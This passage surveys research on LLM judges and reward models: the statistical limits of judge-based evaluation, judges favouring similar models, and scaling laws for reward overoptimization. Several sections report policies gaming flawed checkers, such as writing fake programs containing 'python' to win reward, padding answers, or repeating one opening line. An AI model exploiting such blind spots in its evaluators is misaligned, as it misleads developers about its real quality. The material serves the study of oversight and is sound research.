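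Real models don't fit that pattern exactly, but better models tend to be right on most of the questions that worse ones get right. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and ranked the ten best models of July 2024 with them. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of the questions. Its key scrambled the ranking but didn't fully reverse it, and gave Llama 3 70B itself a perfect score.

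A high agreement rate doesn't rule this out. In the example, the judge is correct on 80% of each model's answers, but its bias is zero for A and +10 points for B. If the agreement rate is $r$, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections add up to $1-r$, so the bias, which is the difference between them, can be as large as $1-r$ in either direction. LLM judges on MT-Bench agreed with experts about 85% of the time. At that rate, a model with a true score of 80% could receive any score from 65% to 95%. To guarantee the right order for two models two points apart, the judge would have to agree with the experts on more than 99% of each model's answers.

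That is the worst case. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random, it ranked the MMLU models almost perfectly. On true-or-false questions, such a judge would score A at 58% and B at 57%, which shrinks the gap to a fifth but keeps the order. The ranking depends on whether the judge's bias differs between models, so a fairly accurate judge can rank them less reliably than a poor one.

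### Correcting the judge with a few expert labels

If experts label a small sample of a model's answers, developers can measure the judge's bias on that sample and subtract it. This is prediction-powered inference. With $n$ expert labels and $N$ further answers that only the judge has scored, the estimate of the model's accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

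For model B, the first term would be about 95% and the second about −10 points, which gives the correct 85%.

The estimate is right on average, but the correction is noisy. On model A's answers, the judge is wrong 20% of the time, equally often in each direction, so $s - \tilde s$ has a variance of 0.2. The true scores have a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Developers would therefore get a more precise estimate from the same expert labels by ignoring the judge. A refined version of the estimate gives the judge's scores a weight $\lambda$, which shrinks to zero when they carry no information.

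Even with the best weight, each expert label can do the work of at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true and the judge's scores across answers. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 expert labels worth up to 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth up to 526. More verdicts from the judge can't raise this ceiling, because the expert labels still have to establish how biased the judge is. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better, unless it also models how errors depend on the question. For model A, $\rho^2$ is only 0.012, so 1,000 expert labels would be worth about 1,012. A judge with the same 80% accuracy but random errors would make them worth about 1,200.

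The paper's main theorem applies when a judge's agreement rate is at least one half but no higher than the evaluated model's true score. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so each expert label used with the judge is worth at most two used without it.

An example shows where the one half comes from. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge misjudges 10% of its answers. The judge is most useful if all its errors are rejections of right answers. It then rejects the 10% of answers that are wrong and another 10% that are right, so an accepted answer is certainly right, but a rejected one is as likely to be right as wrong. This gives $\rho^2 = 0.44$ and $\tau = 1.8$. As the model and the judge both approach perfection, $\tau$ approaches 2.

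Agreement doesn't guarantee any saving either. A judge that rejected a random 10% of this model's answers without reading them would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no bias, but its verdicts would be worthless. Youden's index, $J = p + q - 1$, is a better guide. It is 0 for that judge and 1 for a perfect one. Dorner and colleagues show that $\rho^2$ lies between $4b(1-b)J^2$ and $|J|$.

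They also calculated the best possible saving, $\tau$, on real data. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, $\tau$ exceeded 2 only when the strongest judges scored Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for the experts who compared six chatbots, $\tau$ came close to 2 for some of them but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, $\tau$ stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

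The same mathematics applies to human judges. If the majority verdict of a group of crowdworkers is right less often than the model, their labels can at most double the value of the experts' labels.

### Ways around the limit

A judge that reports how likely an answer is to be right conveys more than one that only accepts or rejects. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each model's answer, $\tau$ rose for every model. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove the limit for graded scores only under prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a better method first converts each graded score into the probability that the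 answer is right. The limit of 2 still holds for the converted scores.

The limit rises when judging is easier than doing. If the judge makes only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the evaluated model's mistakes, the limit becomes $2/\epsilon$, so a judge with a fifth as many errors could make each expert label worth up to ten. A correct reference answer can give a weak judge this advantage. An expert has to write the answer only once per question, and it can then be reused for every later model.

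Estimators need not be unbiased. Chen and colleagues reach the same optimum for binary scores by a different route, which also covers methods whose bias disappears in large samples. Beating the limit therefore takes extra information, and knowing the judge's error rates would be enough. Shen and colleagues calculate the variance of the estimate if developers knew those rates exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(N/n)\,\rho^2}$$

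Here $\theta$ is the model's failure rate. With $\rho^2 = 0.5$ and 100 judge verdicts for every expert label, each expert label would be equivalent to 51, and more verdicts would keep raising that number.

Nobody knows the judge's rates of detection and false alarms exactly, and a wrong assumption about them causes a bias that more data does not remove. If a model fails 5% of the time, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed detection rate. Shen and colleagues therefore only restrict each rate to a range that they estimate from the expert labels. When items were not sorted by the judge's confidence, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. In their two main experiments, the judge was larger than the model it assessed (8 billion parameters against half a billion, and 70 billion against 7 billion), so the results provide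 little evidence about a judge that is weaker than the model.

Certifying that a model is safe enough involves the same risk. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on true failures into a limit on the failures a judge reports. If the limit is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of good answers, the converted limit is $0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 14\%$. But if the judge's false-alarm rate on this model were really 8%, it would also report failures 14% of the time for a model that failed 7.3% of the time.

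A judge's error rates can change a great deal between the models it assesses, so it is risky to save labels by measuring them on one model and reusing them for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, both much larger than the models they assessed, put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind Qwen.

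A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. It divides the observed gap by Youden's index, which for Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the observed gap of 12.7 points by 0.38 gives the 33 points. Prediction-powered inference, with separate expert labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by 14 to 15 points, about three times the true gap.

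Another possibility is to work out which items the judge gets wrong, but Dorner and colleagues found little sign that a judge that is weaker overall is stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\tau$ stayed below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged GPT-4, $\tau$ exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for choosing which answers to send to an expert. The rule consults the expert more often where the judge's expected error is larger, and always where that error passes a threshold. It saves most when items vary widely in difficulty. If developers can't tell which items are hard, the best they can do is consult the expert at a fixed rate, and a weak judge then doesn't help. For binary scores, the judge's mean squared error is $1 - AG$ and the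 variance of the true scores is $b(1-b)$. Whenever $AG \le b$, the error is at least as large as the variance, and the fixed-rate rule sends every answer to the expert.

Earlier models' results can also help evaluators choose which of a new model's answers to label. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) does this by fitting a statistical model to those results. Such methods should work best when the same questions are hard for both old and new models.

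### Judges that share the model's mistakes

In the worked example, whenever the judge and a model were both wrong, they gave the same answer, because a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. Real models often make the same mistakes even when several wrong answers are available. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random wrong answers. Kim and colleagues then used individual models' answers as the answer key for scoring other models. Each judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself and underrate stronger ones, which compresses or reverses the true differences.

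Judges also favor similar models when they read answers written in free text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $c_{\text{observed}}$ is how often two models give the same answer and $c_{\text{chance}}$ is how often they would if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions would agree 41% of the time by chance. If they agree 65% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.40.

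Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, scored with a key, Qwen 2.5 7B got 41% and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). This result is a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

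This problem may grow as models improve. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues also found shared errors in 2026 models, with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all making the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between leading models' errors hardly changed after adjusting for how difficult each item was for small open models. The small models' errors were only weakly correlated with the leading models' errors (0.07), but the small models were far less accurate, at 66%, so choosing a judge that makes different mistakes can mean accepting much lower accuracy.

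A leading model can also share a mistake with the work it judges, even when a cheaper model avoids it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a leading model that praised a bug in a task about intervals. The model solved the task in only one of three attempts, and its own solutions contained versions of the same mistake. A cheaper judge solved the task in all three attempts and was not misled by the bug. Three attempts is a small sample, but testing whether each judge could do the task cost only 3 pence for the cheaper model and 15 pence for the leading one.

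### Measuring a model and training one

All these theorems concern the average score of a finished model. They don't imply that a judge can train a model only up to its own level, and some learners do surpass their teachers. For example, if a judge is right 60% of the time, with random errors, and the model it scores is right 90% of the time, adding the judge's scores to 1,000 expert labels gives an estimate of the model's average score only about as precise as 1,015 expert labels would. But a reward model fitted to enough of that judge's labels would still learn to prefer right answers.

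Correcting a judge's average does not fix its labels for training. Prediction-powered inference subtracts one number from the model's overall score. Subtracting the same number from two answers' scores does not change which is higher, so the judge would still prefer the same wrong answers.

The judge in the worked example, which is right 80% of the time, would train a policy poorly if its errors were predictable from the questions. A policy rewarded for matching the judge would get the most reward by reproducing all its answers, including the 20% that are wrong. If the policy could already answer some of the questions the judge gets wrong, it would lose reward for answering them correctly.

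The limits on measurement affect developers who use a judge to decide which version of a model to keep. If A and B were two versions from the same training run, the developers would keep B, the worse one. Expert labels could correct the comparison, but the developers would need labels for both versions, because the judge's error rates may differ between them.

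## How far a learned reward can be optimized

Training a policy too much against a reward model leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, so developers have to decide when to stop. Researchers have measured how much a policy can be optimized before this happens, and how that limit depends on the size of the reward model and the number of preference labels.

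### Measuring optimization pressure

The usual measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting model $\pi_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the starting model is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the new policy writes only the best 1% of the starting model's answers, each 100 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to keeping only the best 1 in 22,000 answers.

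Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, also applies this pressure. Many papers give its KL divergence as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the divergence can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however large $n$ is. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, because a model hardly ever writes the same long text twice.

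Reward tends to grow with the square root of the KL divergence. To see why, suppose the starting model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its reward. The average reward then rises by $\lambda\sigma^2$ and the divergence is $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, so

$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

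A gain of two standard deviations requires a divergence of 2, and a gain of four requires 8. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no training method can achieve these gains with less divergence unless very high rewards are more common than in a bell curve. Best-of-1,000 comes close to the limit, with an average gain of 3.24 standard deviations when the maximum for its divergence is 3.44.

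### A large reward model in place of people

The square-root rule describes the score that the policy is trained to raise. Measuring true quality at many points during optimization would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

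The gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the curves for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In the first formula, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at the start and $\beta$ is how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The second formula cannot be right close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

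One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy's score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### Where the peak lies

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

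(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the location of the peak.) Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the best possible gain. It also doubles $d^*$, which quadruples the KL divergence at the peak. The table shows these effects for $\alpha = 1$ and two made-up values of $\beta$.

| Answers to choose from | KL | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
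| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 (peak) |

Generating 24 million answers to one question is impractical, so in practice the better reward model helps less than the formula for the peak suggests. With 10 answers, halving $\beta$ raises the gain by only about a fifth. But it makes over-optimization much less harmful. Going from 148 answers to 60,000 loses a third of the gain with the first reward model but still increases the gain with the second.

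For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $\ln d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. This peak is more sensitive to $\beta$ than the best-of-n peak. With $\alpha = 1$, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the maximum gain by 32%, compared with 25% for best-of-n.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning diverges much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with equal proxy scores instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. In their experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

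Methods that skip the reward model follow a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts with direct preference optimization and two related methods, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Under looser limits on divergence, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost immediately.

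### What a larger reward model buys

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger policy gained less because it started out better.

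More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, whereas 8,000 different comparisons did.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a proxy's score can overstate quality. One is noise. If the proxy's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

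$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. But the true gain never turns negative, so noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

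Earlier work at Anthropic showed some of these patterns. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that models trained on ranked pairs predicted rankings much better than models trained only to imitate good answers, and that the advantage often grew with model size. Training on ranked pairs helped little in telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The top-scoring program was sometimes less likely to be correct when it was chosen from a larger set, an early sign of overoptimization.

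*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' choices rose roughly with the logarithm of both model size and the number of labels. To look for overoptimization without new human labels, the researchers split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores at first, but later the one used in training scored it higher. Larger reward models were less prone to this divergence. However, crowdworkers from the same pool labelled both halves, so this test can't reveal a mistake that those workers shared.

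More recent work suggests the benefit of size depends on the kind of question. In *WorldPM* (2025), larger reward models improved steadily with more data on test sets with definite answers, and harder test sets required larger models, but there was no clear trend on test sets of subjective preferences. Size can still help with creative work when another model defines what counts as good. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using judges of different sizes that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Based on the gold model's ratings, the policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge would beat the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge in about 72% of comparisons.

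Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. If they do this $k$ times over the same total distance, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round. Results from the Anthropic assistant project give some support for retraining. When the number of labels was held equal, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained partly on comparisons of newer models' answers. Those comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the original model, 70% on pairs selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on pairs from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

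### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derive one for the best achievable gain. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. Ignoring constants, the gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

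The proof treats training as selecting an answer from a very large pool, where the answers' qualities are independent draws from one bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ of these answers. The labels contain no information about the rest, so a policy that picks one of the rest can expect only average quality. At best, the labels identify the highest-quality answer among the $2M$, whose expected quality is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above average. A KL budget of $K$ sets a separate limit, because it allows the policy to select roughly the best of $e^K$ answers. The lower of the two limits determines the gain.

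Developers can get within a constant factor of this limit by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair. For example, 990 comparisons are enough to rank 45 answers completely. If the labels are noisy, developers can rank each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, and the noise averages out as the number of answers grows.

Because of the logarithm, extra labels bring slow improvement. If every answer is relevant, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million. The rule also helps developers decide when to stop optimizing. Ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or about ten times as many answers in best-of-n sampling. In the theory, optimizing further neither helps nor harms, because the proxy is the best possible estimate given the labels. A real proxy can be badly wrong about unfamiliar answers,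 which is why Gao's curves turn down.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached for any $n$. With the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

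These results make it very unlikely that the gain grows as fast as $\sqrt{M}$. They are weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ in particular, since $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With the larger proxies and clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better. The experiment added comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts.

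The researchers then repeated the test for the two smaller proxies with Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same form still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, so the curve kept its shape. Its height could have changed, because the researchers refitted $a$ and $b$ to the noisy data.

A rough calculation suggests the loss from such noise could be modest. If labels are right 66.4% of the time and the errors are random, each carries about $(2 \times 0.664 - 1)^2 \approx 11\%$ as much information as a perfect label. The 300,000 noisy labels would then carry as much information as about 32,000 clean ones, and this reduction lowers $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 9%. Bradley–Terry noise is also relatively harmless, because it mostly reverses labels on pairs nearly equal in quality.

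### What the experiments hold fixed

The gold-model experiments by Gao and by Aouad vary the size of the learner, the amount of data and the amount of random noise, but not the evaluator's understanding. The gold model is right by definition, so a small proxy makes errors because it learns correct preferences imperfectly. When an under-qualified evaluator supplies the labels, the preferences themselves contain mistakes, and a better learner would only reproduce those mistakes more exactly. A curve for a proxy with 3 million parameters therefore can't predict what would happen with labels from a person who doesn't know the subject.

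In this experiment, the gold model is right by definition. When the proxy chose among 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes, it picked one about a pothole. The gold model gave that answer 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so the pothole counts as the better answer. Gao and colleagues describe the gap between labels and what people actually want as a second source of overoptimization. Their experiments don't capture it, which they call their main limitation.

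Raychev and colleagues found a clearer case. Their gold model had learned from Reddit votes on stories and agreed with 79% of votes on pairs it had not seen. One policy reached a high gold rating while starting 94% of its stories with the same line. A judge that compares two stories written for the same prompt cannot detect this, because the repetition shows only across stories for many different prompts.

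The 2021 Anthropic study offers rare but tentative evidence about human evaluators. When crowdworkers compared chatbots of different sizes, their ratings rose steadily from about 200 million parameters to 13 billion but barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally good, and blamed the plateau on the workers' limited training and an incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, a reward model trained on these workers' labels would have learned little preference for the better model's answers. But the study had no panel of more expert evaluators whose ratings it could compare with the workers'.

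### A judge that misses a flaw

Experiments with automatic checkers show the effect of a blind spot more clearly, because researchers can choose the checker's mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to do sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors in the checker slowed learning but made little difference to the final result. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in one format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

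A checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one did more damage. By about the fiftieth step of training, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the model stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write a fake program with a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could make accuracy collapse, while accepting them on both sides produced more checker errors but only stopped accuracy from improving.

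Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and similarly concluded that whether a policy can learn to exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one of those studies, reversing the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

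These checkers marked one answer at a time. A judge that compares two sums but can't spot small mistakes in them would have to guess or go by something else, such as layout, and neither method would push the policy towards the right answer.

The selection argument shows how much more such a blind spot can cost than random noise. Suppose that the judge's taste and true quality both follow bell curves across the possible answers, with correlation $\rho$. Each standard deviation gained on the judge's taste then brings $\rho$ standard deviations of true quality, so the true gain grows as

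$$\rho\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

To make up for $\rho = 0.5$, developers would have to quadruple both $\log M$ and $K$. Matching what a perfect judge achieves with 600 labels would take about $600^4$, or 130 billion, labels. But developers could offset random errors in 33.6% of labels by collecting about nine times as many. If $\rho$ is zero, no number of labels helps, and if it is negative, more labels make the policy worse.

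A blind spot would also mislead developers about when to stop. Take the reward model with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and suppose that optimization makes some flaw more common, at a cost of $0.5d$ that the judge doesn't notice. The true gain is then

$$d(1 - 0.25d) - 0.5d = d(0.5 - 0.25d)$$

which peaks at 0.25 when $d = 1$, or about 6 answers in best-of-n sampling. By the judge's measure, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 148 answers, where the true gain is zero.

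A better reward model would not fix this. If $\beta$ fell to 0.125, the best gain the judge sees would double from 1 to 2 and move to $d = 4$, where the true gain would still be zero. Fresh labels from the same judge would not help either. The improved reward model could produce a true gain of 0.5 if the developers stopped at $d = 2$, but finding that point would require labels from someone who can see the flaw.

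## Whether better judges produce better trained models

More accurate reward models tend to produce better policies, but not reliably, and training on a reward model with a high accuracy score can still make a policy much worse. Better labels improve the policy only if they make the reward model more accurate on the answers the policy writes and training turns that accuracy into better answers.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

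Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts on mathematics, factual accuracy, safety and other areas. On most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They scored 113 reward models on it, then had each one choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. Reward models with higher scores tended to choose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

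The scores predicted training results less well. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model with 17 of the reward models. The untrained model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones, near the 60.3 that direct preference optimization had reached. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they were built on a different base model from the model being trained. Results were also worse when the two were trained on different prompts.

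Choosing among 16 answers is light optimization, and every answer still comes from the starting model. Reinforcement learning can move the policy to answers that no benchmark contains, which is probably one reason benchmark scores predict its results less well.

Other studies found even weaker links. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models of its time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench trained worse policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and found that scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' ratings, while scores on its own benchmark of cultural awareness explained over 60%. Accuracy seems to predict policy quality better when developers measure it on the kind of task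 they care about.

Two judges with similar accuracy can have opposite effects. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy in two separate runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and one with RRM-32B. The two judges had scored about the same on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. Answers kept improving under Qwen3-14B, but under RRM-32B the policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

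Larger reward models trained better policies in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which compared sizes from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. The largest gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but the choice of reward model made less than 1% difference on code.

An accuracy score counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, although some mistakes matter much more than others in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some mistakes are harmless or even useful. Weighting mistakes by the harm they do usually made accuracy a better predictor of how well the trained policy performs, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

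### Why a less accurate reward model can do better

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones did. They trained reward models to judge whether answers to factual questions were relevant, factual and complete, using different numbers of training steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They used these models to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, and reward models in the middle of each accuracy range produced the best policies.

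This is weak evidence that accuracy does harm. The researchers measured the policies with three other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models under test. They also looked for the best result among many runs, and chance alone will often put the best result at a moderate accuracy. Their explanation, that moderately accurate models give more suitable rewards, also doesn't predict a specific pattern of scores. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave more variable scores for relevance and completeness but less variable scores for factuality.

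Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a firmer reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores the answers that the policy is likely to write. They measure this by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = E_{y\sim\pi}\left[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\right]$$

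where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, averaging the variance over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the learned reward.

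For example, suppose a policy writes each of four answers a quarter of the time.

| Answer | True quality | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.47 | 0.4 |

The first reward model orders all six pairs of answers correctly, but its rewards have a variance of only 0.0005. The second gets three of the six pairs wrong and has a reward variance of 0.0725. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each answer, true quality at first rises seven times as fast with the second model, because that model scores the best answer far above the others.

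Multiplying the first model's scores by ten would reverse this result, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance is still a problem if a reward model uses most of that scale on answers the policy never produces, for example by scoring gibberish at −1 and every sensible answer at about 0.5.

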